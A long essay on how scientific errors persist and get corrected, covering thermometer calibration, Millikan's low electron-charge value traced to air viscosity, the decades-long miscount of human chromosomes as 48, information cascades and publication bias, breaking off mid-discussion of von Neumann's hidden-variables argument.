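The first standard for temperature was touch. People noticed that the liquid in a glass tube rises when things feel warmer, and this agreement was their only reason to trust the tube. They then found that the tube was more reliable than touch. If we hold one hand in hot water and the other in cold, then put both in a lukewarm bucket, the same water feels cold to one hand and warm to the other, while the liquid in the tube stays at a single height. Touch was accurate enough to help people find a better instrument, which they could then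 use to correct touch. Chang compares this to noticing the scratches on his glasses while he is wearing them.

A simple example helps show why this isn't circular. Chang discusses a problem Daniel Fahrenheit met when he tried to measure the temperature of a mixture of two fluids. The vessel warmed or cooled the mixture unless it started at the mixture's temperature, which was what he wanted to find out. Chang's solution is to start the vessel at a guessed temperature, measure the mixture, set the vessel to the measured temperature and repeat.

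Suppose the fluids alone would settle at 60°C, and warming the vessel by a degree takes a tenth as much heat as warming the fluids by a degree. If the vessel starts at 50°C, the mixture settles at 59.1°C. If the vessel starts at 59.1°C, the mixture settles at 59.92°C, and if it starts at 59.92°C, the mixture settles at 59.99°C. Each round divides the error by 11, because the vessel has one-eleventh of the total heat capacity. Regnault could use his mercury thermometers for the same reason, since their errors had only a small effect on his result.

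Physicists later corrected the air thermometer in this way. In 1854 William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, defined an absolute scale of temperature that does not depend on any particular substance. On this scale, the ratio of two temperatures equals the ratio of the heat that a perfect engine takes in at one to the heat it gives out at the other. Nobody can build a perfect engine, but a thermometer filled with an ideal gas would give the same temperatures. Thomson and James Joule forced real gases through a narrow opening. An ideal gas would come out at the same temperature, so the slight cooling of a real gas shows how far it is from ideal. From these results they calculated that an air thermometer reads about 299.6°C when the temperature on the absolute scale is 300°C.

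The correction is itself circular, because its formula contains the absolute temperature, the quantity we are trying to measure. In the method named after Hugh Callendar and Henri Le Chatelier, we write the gas law as pv = (1 − φ)RT, where p is the pressure, v the volume, R a constant, T the absolute temperature and φ the gas's small departure from ideal behaviour. Because φ depends on T, we first estimate φ with the uncorrected air thermometer, then use that estimate to recalibrate the thermometer and estimate φ again.

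At normal pressure, φ is about 0.0012 at the freezing point of water and about 0.0001 at 300°C. An error of 0.4 degrees in the temperature used to calculate φ therefore changes the corrected temperature by less than a thousandth of a degree. Physicists still have to check that the corrections shrink for every gas and that the results from different gases end up agreeing.

Iteration can also fail. Chang accepts that some lines of inquiry reach a dead end, as alchemy did, and then scientists have to start again from somewhere else. The examples suggest that iteration works best when the doubtful standard affects the result only through a small correction. If the result depends entirely on that standard, repeating the calculation won't help.

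### When agreement hides an error

Instruments that agree may share an error, and Thomson and Joule's figures show that Regnault's air thermometers did. The thermometers agreed to within 0.3 degrees, but at 300°C they would all have read about 0.4 degrees too low. Regnault had compared thermometers containing air at different densities, which couldn't reveal an error that came from using air.

Comparing different gases would have revealed the error, but the differences were too small for Regnault's equipment to detect. In the 1880s Chappuis, working at the international bureau of weights and measures at Sèvres, found that hydrogen and nitrogen thermometers differ by about a hundredth of a degree between 0 and 100°C. Nitrogen and carbon dioxide thermometers differ by up to 0.06 degrees over the same range.

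Chang argues that we can judge a standard only by qualities we can examine, such as consistency, precision and success in predicting new phenomena. Even if truth is the ultimate aim of science, we can't use it as a test, because we can't look up the real temperature and compare it with the reading. The NYU notes quote his conclusion that if we want to be able to assess scientific progress, "it cannot mean closer approach to the truth."

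The first part of this reply is hard to dispute, but the conclusion is less secure, because qualities we can examine may be evidence of something we can't. Isaac (2019), in *Epistemic Loops and Measurement Realism*, accepts Chang's history but argues that successful measurements still give us information about fixed quantities in the world. His evidence is agreement between methods that rest on different theories. Jean Perrin worked out Avogadro's number, the number of particles in a mole (a standard amount of a substance), from the jiggling of small particles in a liquid. Others used the glow of hot bodies or the blue of the sky, and Robert Millikan used falling drops of oil. These methods all assume that matter consists of particles, but none assumes how many there are, so it would be a strange coincidence if they all gave the same wrong number.

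Thermometry has similar cases. Claude Pouillet measured the freezing point of mercury with an air thermometer, alcohol thermometers and an electrical device, and got results near −40°C with all of them. The potter Josiah Wedgwood judged the heat of a kiln by how much a piece of clay shrank in it, and his critics preferred other methods. Chang thinks each of the methods they preferred was as poorly established as Wedgwood's, and that their main strength was their agreement with one another.

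Agreement between methods can rule out large errors, but a small one can remain. Millikan's oil-drop experiment gave roughly the same value for Avogadro's number as the other methods, yet his result was wrong by more than half a per cent.

### Millikan's oil drops

Millikan sprayed tiny drops of oil between two metal plates. He timed a drop as it fell under gravity, then switched on a voltage and timed it as it rose. The charges he calculated were whole-number multiples of a single amount, the charge of one electron. In 1913 he put it at 1.592 × 10⁻¹⁹ coulombs, with a stated error of 0.003 × 10⁻¹⁹. The modern value is 1.602 × 10⁻¹⁹, so his figure was about 0.6% too low.

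The fault lay mainly in the viscosity of air, a measure of how strongly air resists a moving object. According to Stokes's law, the drag on a small sphere is 6πηav, where η is the viscosity, a is the radius and v is the speed. Viscosity affects the calculated charge in two ways:

- Millikan inferred the radius of a drop from the speed of its fall. At a steady speed the drag equals the weight, which is proportional to a³. So a³ is proportional to ηa, and a is proportional to the square root of η.
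- He inferred the electric force on the drop from the drag, which is proportional to ηa. Since a is itself proportional to the square root of η, the force, and so the charge, is proportional to η to the power 3/2.

If the viscosity is 0.42% too low, the charge comes out 0.42 × 1.5, or about 0.63%, too low. That is the size of Millikan's error. Here the doubtful number counts for more than its full weight, so Millikan could not have removed the error by repeating the calculation. (He also had to adjust Stokes's law for the smallest drops, which makes little difference to this argument.)

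Millikan knew that viscosity was a weak point, and wrote in *On the Elementary Electrical Charge and the Avogadro Constant* that it introduced as much uncertainty as anything in the method. His earlier measurements agreed so well that he expected any remaining error to lie in the constants he put into the formula, and he spent about three years having them remeasured. He also found that drops drifting towards or away from his telescope had caused an error of nearly 2%, and he built a new optical system to prevent it.

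Millikan had two new measurements of the viscosity of air made at his laboratory, one by Lachlan Gilchrist using concentric cylinders and one by I. M. Rapp using a narrow tube. They finished their calculations at different universities without knowing each other's results, which agreed to within one part in 600. Millikan averaged these two values with the best earlier value from each of three other methods. All five were within one part in 1,000 of the average, 0.0001824 in the units of the time, and he concluded that the true value was too.

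If viscosity accounts for his whole error, the true value was about 0.0001832, and all five results were between 0.3% and 0.5% too low. They came from different methods in different laboratories over 27 years, so they were about as independent as anyone could expect. His case therefore casts doubt on the view that agreement between different methods guarantees accuracy, at least to within a fraction of a per cent.

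But Millikan had chosen the five himself, which partly explains why they agreed. In a footnote he excluded a group of German results about 1.3% higher than his average. He had good reasons. The experimenters at Leipzig and Halle had not been trying to measure absolute viscosity, several had used the same tube, and the tubes were only about 0.007 centimetres wide. A percentage error in the width produces one four times as large in the viscosity, so misjudging the width by a third of one per cent would explain the difference. The true value lay between the two groups, though closer to the results he kept.

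### How physicists found the error

The Swedish physicist Manne Siegbahn won a Nobel Prize for measuring X-ray wavelengths precisely. Europhysics News' *A Tribute to Manne Siegbahn* (2017) gives the law behind such measurements, nλ = 2d sin φ, where λ is the wavelength, d is the distance between layers of atoms in a crystal, φ is the angle at which the crystal reflects the X-rays strongly, and n is a whole number. Siegbahn could measure the angle very precisely, but he also needed d to calculate the wavelength.

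Physicists could not measure the spacing d between layers of atoms in a crystal directly, so they calculated it from the volume per atom. They divided the volume of a piece of crystal by the number of atoms in it, which they got from Avogadro's number. They calculated Avogadro's number by dividing the charge of a mole of electrons, which chemists knew from electrolysis, by Millikan's value for the charge of a single electron. Because Millikan's value was too low, they overestimated the number of atoms in the crystal and underestimated the spacing. The calculated volume per atom was proportional to the electron's charge, so the calculated spacing was proportional to the cube root of the charge. An error of 0.6% in the charge therefore made the spacing, and every wavelength calculated from it, about 0.2% too short.

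So an error in the viscosity of air had carried over into the wavelengths of X-rays. Other laboratories could keep repeating the crystal measurements without noticing the error, because they all calculated d in the same way.

Physicists solved this problem by measuring the wavelength with a ruled grating instead of a crystal. A ruled grating is a surface cut with fine parallel lines, whose spacing can be measured directly. Once physicists know the wavelength, they can find the spacing of a crystal and work backwards to the charge of the electron, without using air or oil. A small percentage error in the wavelength becomes about three times as large in the charge, so the method needs very good gratings.

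*Three nobel prizes later* (Allchin, 2024) credits a graduate student with correcting an error that had lasted 15 years. The student corrected work for which his adviser had won a Nobel Prize, along with errors by two other prizewinners. Allchin's summary gives no names, but Siegbahn and the physicist E. Bäcklin fit the description. The published values suggest that several people corrected the error more gradually.

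Bäcklin's 1929 value for the charge was 1.5988 × 10⁻¹⁹ coulombs, with a stated error of 0.0048. It was higher than Millikan's, but the two ranges overlapped, so a cautious reader could have attributed the difference to chance. In 1931 J. A. Bearden published 1.6031, with an error of only 0.0010. His value exceeded Millikan's by 11 times his own stated error and nearly four times Millikan's. In 1935 Bäcklin, Bearden and another physicist, Söderman, published X-ray values between 1.6023 and 1.6030.

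Bäcklin and Bearden had shown that something was wrong, but the X-ray values could still have been the wrong ones, because the gratings might have misled everyone or the crystals might have been irregular. In 1936 G. Kellström published a new value for the electron's charge, based on a new measurement of the viscosity of air. He got 1.6071, with an error of 0.0037. This was somewhat too high, and it implies a viscosity about 0.6% above Millikan's when 0.4% would have been enough. But it brought the oil-drop result closer to the X-ray values than to Millikan's, and it gave a reason why Millikan's result had been too low, which was that he had used too low a figure for the viscosity of air.

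The oil-drop method took time to become reliable. In the same year, Bäcklin and Flemberg published an oil-drop value of 1.5850, even lower than Millikan's. Physicists preferred the X-ray values because several agreed closely and because the viscosity of air explained the old discrepancy.

*Millikan's Oil-Drop Experiment*, a supplement to a physics textbook, gets the arithmetic wrong in its brief account. It gives the discrepancy as about 0.4% and the correction to the viscosity as about 0.5%. A student can catch the error with the formula and a calculator. The calculated charge varies as the 3/2 power of the viscosity, so a 0.5% correction would raise it by 0.75%, but the two charges printed in the same paragraph differ by 0.6%.

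### Did physicists defer to Millikan?

In Richard Feynman's well-known account, each value of the electron's charge measured after Millikan's was a little higher than the last, until the values settled at the right number. Feynman thought physicists were ashamed of this history. He said that when they got a value far above Millikan's, they looked for a mistake and found a reason to discard it, but when they got one close to Millikan's, they didn't look so hard.

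SciPython's *Measurements of the electron charge over time* (2021) lists 17 published values that we can compare with the story. Most are below, in units of 10⁻¹⁹ coulombs. The last column gives each value's distance from the modern value, 1.60218, as a multiple of the error the physicists stated.

| Year | Physicist | Basis | Charge | Stated error | Distance from modern value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
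| 1913 | Millikan | Oil drops | 1.5920 | 0.0030 | 3.4 below |
| 1928 | Wadlund | X-rays | 1.5924 | 0.0023 | 4.3 below |
| 1929 | Birge | Review | 1.5911 | 0.0016 | 6.9 below |
| 1929 | Bäcklin | X-rays | 1.5988 | 0.0048 | 0.7 below |
| 1931 | Bearden | X-rays | 1.6031 | 0.0010 | 0.9 above |
| 1935 | Bäcklin | X-rays | 1.6028 | 0.0008 | 0.8 above |
| 1935 | Söderman | X-rays | 1.6030 | 0.0010 | 0.8 above |
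| 1935 | Bearden | X-rays | 1.6023 | 0.00017 | 0.7 above |
| 1936 | Kellström | Oil drops, new viscosity | 1.6071 | 0.0037 | 1.3 above |
| 1936 | Bäcklin and Flemberg | Oil drops | 1.5850 | 0.0027 | 6.4 below |
| 1936 | Birge | Review | 1.6021 | 0.00017 | 0.5 below |
| 1939 | Dunnington | Review | 1.60194 | 0.00013 | 1.8 below |
| 1951 | DuMond and Cohen | Review | 1.60185 | 0.000023 | 14 below |

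Measured values of the electron's charge stayed near Millikan's until 1929, then jumped past the modern value by 1931 instead of climbing slowly towards it. After that they mostly drifted slightly downwards. Bearden published a value far above Millikan's instead of explaining it away. The jump came when physicists changed their method, as we would expect if the main problem was Millikan's figure for the viscosity of air rather than their respect for him.

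The list doesn't completely rule out that physicists were biased toward Millikan's value. It includes only papers that SciPython's author managed to obtain, with nothing between 1917 and 1928, and it can't include results that physicists discarded before publication. Wadlund's value is suspicious because he used X-rays and still got almost exactly Millikan's number. He may have stopped looking for errors when he reached the expected answer, as Feynman suggested physicists did, or the match may have been chance.

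Millikan's footnote about the German viscosities looks more like the habit Feynman described. He examined the results that disagreed with his average and found reasons to reject them. Even when the reasons are good, as his were, an experimenter who looks for faults only in unwelcome results will end up with results that agree too closely. One safeguard is to settle all the corrections before seeing how they change the answer. Gilchrist and Rapp had some protection of this kind, since neither could adjust his work to match the other's.

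### Error bars that are too short

Millikan's stated error was too small, which is common in physics. *Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants* (Henrion and Fischhoff 2012, first published in 1986) compared old estimates of physical constants with later, more accurate ones and found that physicists had tended to understate their uncertainty. The basic method, which we use in the last column of the table, is to divide the actual miss by the stated error. If the stated errors are realistic, about two-thirds of results should miss by less than the stated error, and 95% by less than twice the stated error.

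Of the 17 electron charges on SciPython's list, six missed the true value by more than three error bars. Some physicists at the time used a shorter error bar, the "probable error", which should contain the true value only half the time. Even if all 17 error bars were probable errors, we would expect fewer than one miss that large. The six are not independent, since two are Millikan's own values and Birge's 1929 review relied heavily on him, but that leaves three others. By contrast, the X-ray values from 1929 to 1935 were all within one error bar of the true value.

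Youden, in *Systematic errors in physical constants*, explains why such misses happen. Experimenters often calculated their error from the scatter of repeated observations under carefully controlled conditions. When two laboratories measured the same constant, their results almost always differed by many times the errors they had calculated. Scatter reflects only errors that vary from one observation to the next. Millikan could have timed a million drops without learning anything about his value for the viscosity of air, because he used the same value for every drop.

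Later physicists corrected Millikan but still faced the problem. DuMond and Cohen's 1951 value was about 30 times closer to the truth than his, but it was off by 14 times the error they stated.

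## Why do wrong facts stay in textbooks for decades?

Physicists corrected Millikan's value for the electron's charge within about 20 years, after they found a new way to measure it. Biologists took 33 years to correct the number of human chromosomes, the threadlike structures in our cells that carry the genes, from 48 to 46, even though this only required counting them. *History and evolution of cytogenetics* (Ferguson-Smith, 2015) counts at least 40 studies that confirmed the wrong number, so biologists were not neglecting the question.

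### How Painter arrived at 48

Chromosomes are hard to count because they appear as separate objects only while a cell is dividing. The first people to try, in the 1890s, often used the corpses of executed criminals. Chromosomes clump together soon after death, so these early counts were around 24. Kevles (1985), in *Human Chromosomes*, describes how the Belgian cytologist Hans von Winiwarter avoided the problem by using fresh tissue from surgery. In 1912 he reported 48 chromosomes for women and 47 for men, and explained the difference by supposing that women have two X chromosomes and men only one.

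Theophilus Painter, a zoologist at the University of Texas, got fresh tissue from a former student who worked at the state mental institution in Austin, where doctors sometimes castrated patients. In the testes of three men, Painter found the small Y chromosome that Winiwarter had missed. He was less sure of the total number of chromosomes. In *The Y-chromosome in mammals* (1921), he gave a range of 45 to 48 but added that he had found only 46 in the clearest cells. In mid-1921 he wrote to a colleague that his best counts now gave 48, and he published a full report in 1923.

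Painter had some reason to prefer 48 chromosomes. Adding the Y chromosome to Winiwarter's 47 gives 48 for men, the same as Winiwarter's figure for women. Painter also counted 24 in the cells that should contain half the full number. But Bentley Glass recalls in *Theophilus Shickel Painter* (1990) that some cells seemed to show 48 and others 46, and that Painter relied on his "best cell". Glass had been Painter's student and later repeated the figure of 48 in his own textbook.

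Painter finished drawing all the chromosomes in a cell before he counted them, so that he couldn't adjust the drawing to reach a particular number. Martin and Lynch (2009) quote him on this in *Counting Things and People*, and also on a drawing in which he counted 50. Like everyone at the time, Painter cut his tissue into thin slices, and this cell was spread over two of them. He concluded that the blade had probably cut some chromosomes in half. That was a sensible explanation, but it could just as easily have explained how a cell with 46 chromosomes gave a count of 48, and he had no reason to look for an explanation when he counted 48.

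### Hsu's better slides

In 1952 Tao-Chiuh Hsu, who had taken his doctorate at Painter's university, was studying cultured spleen cells from a human fetus when he noticed that the chromosomes on some slides were well spread out instead of tangled as usual. He spent months varying the preparation before he worked out that someone must have accidentally washed the cells on those slides in a salt solution that was too weak. Cells swell in such a solution, which gives the chromosomes room to separate. Makino and Hughes independently discovered the same technique that year. Ferguson-Smith notes that Russian scientists had been using it since 1934, but researchers in the West hadn't heard about it.

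All three men still got the wrong number. Balderman and Lichtman (2011) report in *A History of the Discovery of Random X Chromosome Inactivation* that Hsu counted 48 chromosomes in 91 of 124 spleen cells and in all four of his skin cells, and the correct 46 in only 11 cells. Hsu later admitted that he often "had difficulty in getting the count to equal 48", and compared himself to a football player who intercepts the ball, runs 40 yards and drops it just short of the line. In the same year as Hsu's count, another cytologist, Leo Sachs, reaffirmed 48 and wrote that "the correct technique has given the correct chromosome number."

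### Tjio and Levan count again

Joe Hin Tjio and Albert Levan, who corrected the human chromosome count at the University of Lund in Sweden, had worked mainly on plants. They wanted to study the shapes of the chromosomes and had no plan to recount them. Levan had recently found 48 in a cultured human cell and had taken this for the normal number.

Tjio and Levan, in *The Chromosome Number of Man* (1956), describe growing lung cells from four human embryos and preparing them in three steps. They first added colchicine, which stops cells partway through division, so that they would have many dividing cells to look at. Next they used Hsu's weak salt solution, but for only a minute or two, because they thought it blurred the chromosomes' outlines. Finally they squashed the cells flat instead of slicing them, which kept the chromosomes whole. They squashed many cells one at a time under the microscope,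 pressing with a needle and watching to make sure no chromosome escaped.

Joe Hin Tjio and Albert Levan counted the chromosomes in 265 dividing human cells and found 46 in all but four. In those four doubtful cases they counted 47 or 48, perhaps because they had pressed one or two stray chromosomes into the group.

Tjio and Levan used their judgement too, as Painter had with the cell with 50 chromosomes. They often found cells with fewer than 46, and they left these out because the cells looked damaged. Leaving out low counts can only raise the average, so it can't explain why they got a lower number than everyone else. They had also expected to find 48.

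The lung cells that Tjio and Levan studied could conceivably have lost two chromosomes. They therefore wanted someone to check the cells that give rise to sperm before they announced a number for the whole species. Charles Ford and John Hamerton did this within the year and found 23 pairs. According to Martin and Lynch, the field accepted the new number almost immediately.

How the discovery happened is less certain than the count itself. Distillations' *Joe Hin Tjio Counts Chromosomes* (2024) describes Tjio working alone at two in the morning while Levan was away for Christmas. In *50 years after* (2006), Arnason compared the participants' recollections with the laboratory's logbook and found that Tjio's dates don't match it. He thinks that Levan made the first rough counts just before Christmas 1955 and that Tjio made the first conclusive slides in early January.

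### Poor technique or expectation?

Painter's slides were very bad. When Hsu examined some of them decades later, he couldn't make sense of the twisted, crowded chromosomes, and he was amazed that Painter had come so close to the correct count. Kevles compares slicing a cell to slicing a meat loaf with an egg in it. The cytologist had to add up the pieces in two or three slices, and could easily count a cut chromosome twice. Chromosomes also overlapped, and one bent chromosome could look like two straight ones.

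These problems might explain Painter's error, but they don't explain why so many others made exactly the same one. Cut chromosomes make a count too high and hidden ones make it too low, so the results should vary. Carr (2020), in *Painter karyotype*, suggests that one pair of chromosomes has a narrow section that makes it look like two pairs joined end to end, which would produce a count of 48 every time. Glass defends his teacher by pointing out that Painter's tissue came from men with mental disorders, who sometimes have extra chromosomes. This can't account for the dozens of later studies that also found 48.

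Hsu's results are better evidence that expectation mattered, because his slides were much clearer. Tjio and Levan thought an excellent photograph of his, published in a 1953 book by the botanist Cyril Darlington, agreed better with 46 than with 48. They thought the same of many other published photographs. So for several years, readers could have found evidence against the textbook number in the pictures that biologists had published alongside it.

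Some researchers counted 46 human chromosomes instead of the accepted 48 and assumed the mistake was theirs. In the spring of 1955, Eva Hansen-Melander, Yngve Melander and Stig Kullander stopped a study of liver cells from human embryos because they repeatedly counted 46 chromosomes and couldn't find the other two. Tjio and Levan heard about this only after they had concluded that the number was 46. Balderman and Lichtman report that several other scientists had also found 46 and assumed their technique was at fault.

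Something similar happened in London that year. The physician Paul Polani suspected that women with Turner's syndrome, who have undeveloped ovaries, lack one of the two X chromosomes. He and the anatomist Gordon Thomas prepared cells from three such women and seven other people. In one cell they counted 45 chromosomes, the correct number for a woman with a single X, but they distrusted the result, partly because they expected a woman missing one chromosome to have 47.

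Poor technique and expectation together sustained the wrong chromosome count. Painter's slides were unclear enough that he could choose between 46 and 48, and once he had published, other people knew which number they were supposed to see. Expectation could decide a count only when the slides were ambiguous. When Tjio and Levan removed most of the ambiguity, they counted 46 even though they expected 48.

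Scientists need not ignore their expectations. Martin and Lynch describe a modern technician who found an extra copy of chromosome 1 at the edge of a cell and deleted it from the image. It was slightly blurred, so it had probably drifted in from another cell, and people rarely have three copies of that chromosome. Painter reasoned about his count of 50 in much the same way, but the technician had a better way of checking, because laboratories now sort chromosomes into numbered pairs. Sorting shows which chromosome is missing or extra, and Martin and Lynch compare it to taking attendance instead of counting the heads in a crowd.

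### How sensible people copy a mistake

The biologists who deferred to the textbook may have been acting reasonably. In an information cascade, people sensibly copy earlier judgements and so add no new evidence. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) gives the example of a paper that one journal has rejected. A referee at a second journal who hears about the rejection should count it against the paper, since the first referee may have noticed a problem. If the second journal also rejects it, a third referee has even more reason to do so, although the second may have relied partly on the first.

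Suppose people choose, one after another, between two answers. Each has private evidence that points to the right answer two times in three. They can see what earlier people chose, but not the evidence behind those choices. If the evidence for both answers is equal, they follow their own.

The first person has only their own evidence, so they follow it. The second person can infer that evidence from the first person's choice. If the second person's evidence points the other way, the two cancel out, so the second person also follows their own evidence. The first two choices therefore reveal what both people saw.

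If both chose the same answer, the third person should choose it too, whatever the third person's own evidence, because two pieces of evidence outweigh one. The fourth person knows this, and so learns nothing from the third person's choice. That leaves the fourth in the same position as the third, and so on down the line. There are three ways this can begin:

| Evidence of the first two people | Probability | What happens next |
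|---|---|---|
| Both right | 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9 | Everyone chooses the right answer |
| Both wrong | 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9 | Everyone chooses the wrong answer |
| One right, one wrong | 4/9 | The evidence cancels and the next two people start again |

Sooner or later a pair will agree, and they are four times as likely to agree on the right answer as on the wrong one. The group therefore gets stuck on the wrong answer one time in five, however large it is. If 101 people showed one another their evidence and took a majority vote, they would be wrong less than one time in 3,000.

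In the version of the model that Bikhchandani and his colleagues analyse, people whose evidence is balanced toss a coin, so they sometimes discard good evidence. The group is wrong two times in seven, not much better than the one time in three for a person working alone. More accurate evidence helps a great deal. If private evidence is right nine times in ten and people follow it when in doubt, the group is wrong only about one time in 82.

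A cascade also makes the evidence look much stronger than it is. After the first two people agree, the odds are 4 to 1 that they are right, and those odds don't change when the next thousand people copy them. A textbook author who mistakes 40 matching reports for 40 independent observations, each twice as likely to be right as wrong, would put the odds at 2⁴⁰ to 1, or about a trillion to one.

For the same reason, a cascade can end suddenly. If someone has a new method that is right nine times in ten, and its result contradicts the group's view, the odds of 9 to 1 for the new result outweigh the group's 4 to 1, so that person should trust the new method. Others who know how good the method is should then reconsider too.

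### Does the model fit the chromosome count?

Some of the history fits the model well. Winiwarter and Painter got similar numbers early on. Later researchers who found 46, such as the Melanders and Kullander, trusted the published count over their own, much like the third person in the model. Biologists also changed their minds quickly in 1956, as we would expect if 40 confirmations had added little evidence to the first few.

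But people in the model can't see each other's evidence, whereas cytologists published drawings and photographs along with their counts. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021), a later survey of the subject, reports that the group always reaches the right answer eventually if its members can see one another's evidence as well as their choices. This didn't happen with chromosomes, because the readers of the photographs also expected to see 48.

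Hsu is the hardest case for the cascade model. People in a cascade know that their own evidence points the other way, but decide that the group probably knows better. Hsu struggled with his slides until he saw 48 chromosomes, then reported this as a new observation, rather than seeing 46 and deferring to Painter. His slides were also so much better than Painter's that they should have been enough to break a cascade.

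The model also depends on the assumption that people make errors independently. Researchers who all sliced their tissue were prone to the same kind of mistake, so even 40 honest counts by people who had never heard of Painter would have been weaker evidence than they seemed.

Finally, everyone in the model announces a choice, but the Melanders and Kullander didn't announce that they agreed with Painter. They abandoned their study because it didn't find 48 chromosomes. Other biologists could read about the studies that did, but not about these counts of 46 until Tjio and Levan mentioned them.

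### Missing results

*Publication bias and the canonization of false facts* (Silas Nissen and colleagues, 2016) models how unpublished results affect which claims scientists accept as fact. In the model, scientists' confidence in a claim rises or falls with each published result until they either accept the claim as fact or drop it. Researchers are more likely to publish positive results than negative ones, so false claims often become accepted facts in the model unless researchers publish enough of their negative results.

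Wrong facts can stay in textbooks because many negative results are never published. Suppose researchers test a false claim 1,000 times, using a method that wrongly gives a positive result 5% of the time. They would get about 50 positive results and 950 negative ones. If they publish all of the positive results but only one in 20 of the negative ones, readers see about 50 positive results and 48 negative ones.

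A positive result is 16 times as likely if the claim is true (80% against 5%), while a negative result is less than five times as likely if the claim is false (95% against 20%). If equal numbers of each are published, readers who don't realise that results are missing will therefore become more and more confident in the false claim. To prevent this, researchers would have to publish at least 9% of their negative results. With weaker studies they would have to publish more, because each negative result would be weaker evidence that the claim is false. If the method detected only 35% of true claims, they would have to publish 27%.

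The calculation assumes that researchers keep testing the claim, but Ioannidis's figures suggest that such testing is rare, at least in psychology. It also assumes that readers take the literature at face value. Nissen and his colleagues found that scientists could tell true claims from false ones more easily if negative results became easier to publish as a claim neared acceptance. The Melanders and Kullander faced the opposite situation, because everyone was so sure that humans had 48 chromosomes that a count of 46 looked like a failed experiment.

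### Copying through citations

Most scientists who repeat a fact haven't tested it. They cite someone else, who may also have cited someone else. In *How citation distortions create unfounded authority* (2009), Steven Greenberg traced the citations of one claim through the medical literature. The claim was that the muscles of people with inclusion body myositis, a wasting disease, produce beta amyloid and are damaged by it. Beta amyloid is a protein that also builds up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease.

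Greenberg mapped 242 papers that discussed the claim and 675 citations between them. Among the early papers with experimental data, four supported the claim and six weakened or contradicted it. The four supportive papers received 94% of the citations to this group. Many later papers repeated the claim without adding any data. Some authors also cited a paper's hypothesis as if the paper had proved it. Greenberg found the same habits in applications for research grants.

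Greenberg counted 220,553 chains of citations that supported the claim. Such chains can multiply quickly from a few experiments. If every review cites two earlier reviews, and each of those cites two more, after ten steps there are 1,024 chains, and all of them may lead back to one laboratory. His analysis shows that the number of papers repeating the claim was a poor guide to the evidence, though it doesn't prove that the claim is false.

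Copying can also introduce new mistakes. Balderman and Lichtman write that Tjio and Levan found 46 chromosomes in 252 of 256 cells. The original paper gives 261 of 265. The error doesn't change the conclusion, but anyone who takes the count from their history instead of the original paper will repeat it.

### What happens after a failed replication?

Researchers may keep citing a finding after others have tried and failed to repeat it. In 2015 a large group of psychologists reported that about 60% of the findings they had tested from leading journals did not replicate. Seven years later, according to von Hippel (2023) in *When Does Science Self-Correct?*, other researchers were citing those findings just as much as the ones that had replicated, and they rarely mentioned the failures.

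He was summarising his own 2022 study, *Is psychological science self-correcting?*, which tracked citations to 98 articles published in 2008. The articles that failed to replicate lost only 5% to 9% of their citations relative to those that succeeded, a difference that could be due to chance. Fewer than 3% of the papers that cited an original article also cited the attempt to replicate it.

An author may cite a doubtful finding only to explain where an idea came from, so a citation is not always an endorsement. The psychologists also reported all their replications together in one paper, so someone looking up a single finding could easily miss that it had failed to replicate. A failed replication can't change what authors believe or teach if they haven't heard about it.

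### When somebody needs the right answer

Von Hippel argues that scientists correct errors faster when they need the result for something practical. In 1900 Wilhelm Ostwald, one of Germany's most eminent chemists, announced that he had made ammonia from the nitrogen in air, and he offered the process to the chemical company BASF for a million marks. BASF needed a process that worked, so it asked a junior chemist, Carl Bosch, to repeat it. Bosch got a few drops of ammonia, and then the reaction stopped. He eventually traced the nitrogen to an impurity in the iron Ostwald had used as a catalyst. Ostwald complained that the company had given the job to an inexperienced know-nothing, but he couldn't make the process work either, and he withdrew his patent application.

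A wrong figure can survive for a long time if nobody needs it. In 1878 an article put the amount of gold in seawater at 65 micrograms per litre. After the First World War, Fritz Haber hoped to pay Germany's war reparations by extracting gold from the sea. Without first checking the figure, he spent years developing a method that would have been profitable at that concentration. When he tried it at sea in 1923, 45 years after the article, he found less than a ten-thousandth of the gold he expected.

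Martin and Lynch point out that the accepted human chromosome number, 48, was good enough for a catalogue of animal species, its main use until doctors began looking for chromosomal causes of disease in the 1950s. The error then hindered their research. In 1952 Ursula Mittwoch, at University College London, examined sex cells from a man with Down's syndrome to see whether his chromosomes were abnormal. She counted 24, exactly half of 48, which implied that they were normal. If she had known that the normal number in sex cells was 23, the same count would have suggested an extra chromosome. Marthe Gautier and her colleagues in Paris found that extra chromosome in 1958, two years after Tjio and Levan published the correct count.

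Practical need corrects errors best when failure is obvious. BASF could see that it had no ammonia, and Haber could weigh his gold. A doctor can't as easily tell whether a patient would have recovered without the treatment, which helps explain why physicians kept bleeding patients for centuries.

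## Why were some correct objections ignored when they were first made?

Most of the biologists who counted 46 chromosomes before 1956 assumed they had made a mistake and kept quiet. But a correction can also fail after it is made public. In 1935 the German philosopher and physicist Grete Hermann published an objection to a famous argument about quantum mechanics, but it had little effect until John Bell made the same objection in 1966. Number theorists dismissed Kurt Heegner's 1952 solution of one of Gauss's problems for about 15 years. Vladimir Voevodsky kept believing one of his theorems for 15 years after another mathematician announced a counterexample.

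### Von Neumann's argument

Quantum mechanics usually predicts only how likely each result of a measurement is. Even when physicists prepare many particles in exactly the same way, their measurements still vary. Perhaps the particles differ in ways that the theory leaves out, much as two coin tosses differ in speed and height. Physicists call these missing details hidden variables. In a 1932 book, the mathematician John von Neumann argued that nobody could add hidden variables to quantum mechanics without giving up basic parts of the theory.

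His argument uses the rule that the average of the sum of two quantities equals the sum of their averages. This is obvious if we can measure both quantities on the same particle, because we can add the results. But physicists can't measure some pairs of quantities together, and to measure the sum of such a pair they need a third, quite different experiment.

*Von Neumann's 'No Hidden Variables' Proof* (Bub, 2010) gives the example of spin, a property that makes an electron behave like a tiny magnet. In suitable units, measuring an electron's spin along a direction x always gives +1 or −1, and so does measuring it along y, at right angles to x. To measure the sum of the two, a physicist turns the apparatus to the direction halfway between them and multiplies the result by √2, which gives +√2 or −√2 (about ±1.41). But if the electron already had a spin of +1 or −1 in each direction, the two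 values would add up to 2, 0 or −2, never to ±√2.

The averages do add up. Suppose a physicist prepares electrons for which the sum always comes out as +√2. Quantum mechanics then predicts +1 along x for about 85% of them and −1 for the rest, which is an average of 0.71, and the same along y. A mixture of four kinds of electron would produce these results:

| Hidden x | Hidden y | Share of electrons | x + y | Result when the sum is measured |
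|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 72.9% | 2 | 1.41 |
| +1 | −1 | 12.5% | 0 | 1.41 |
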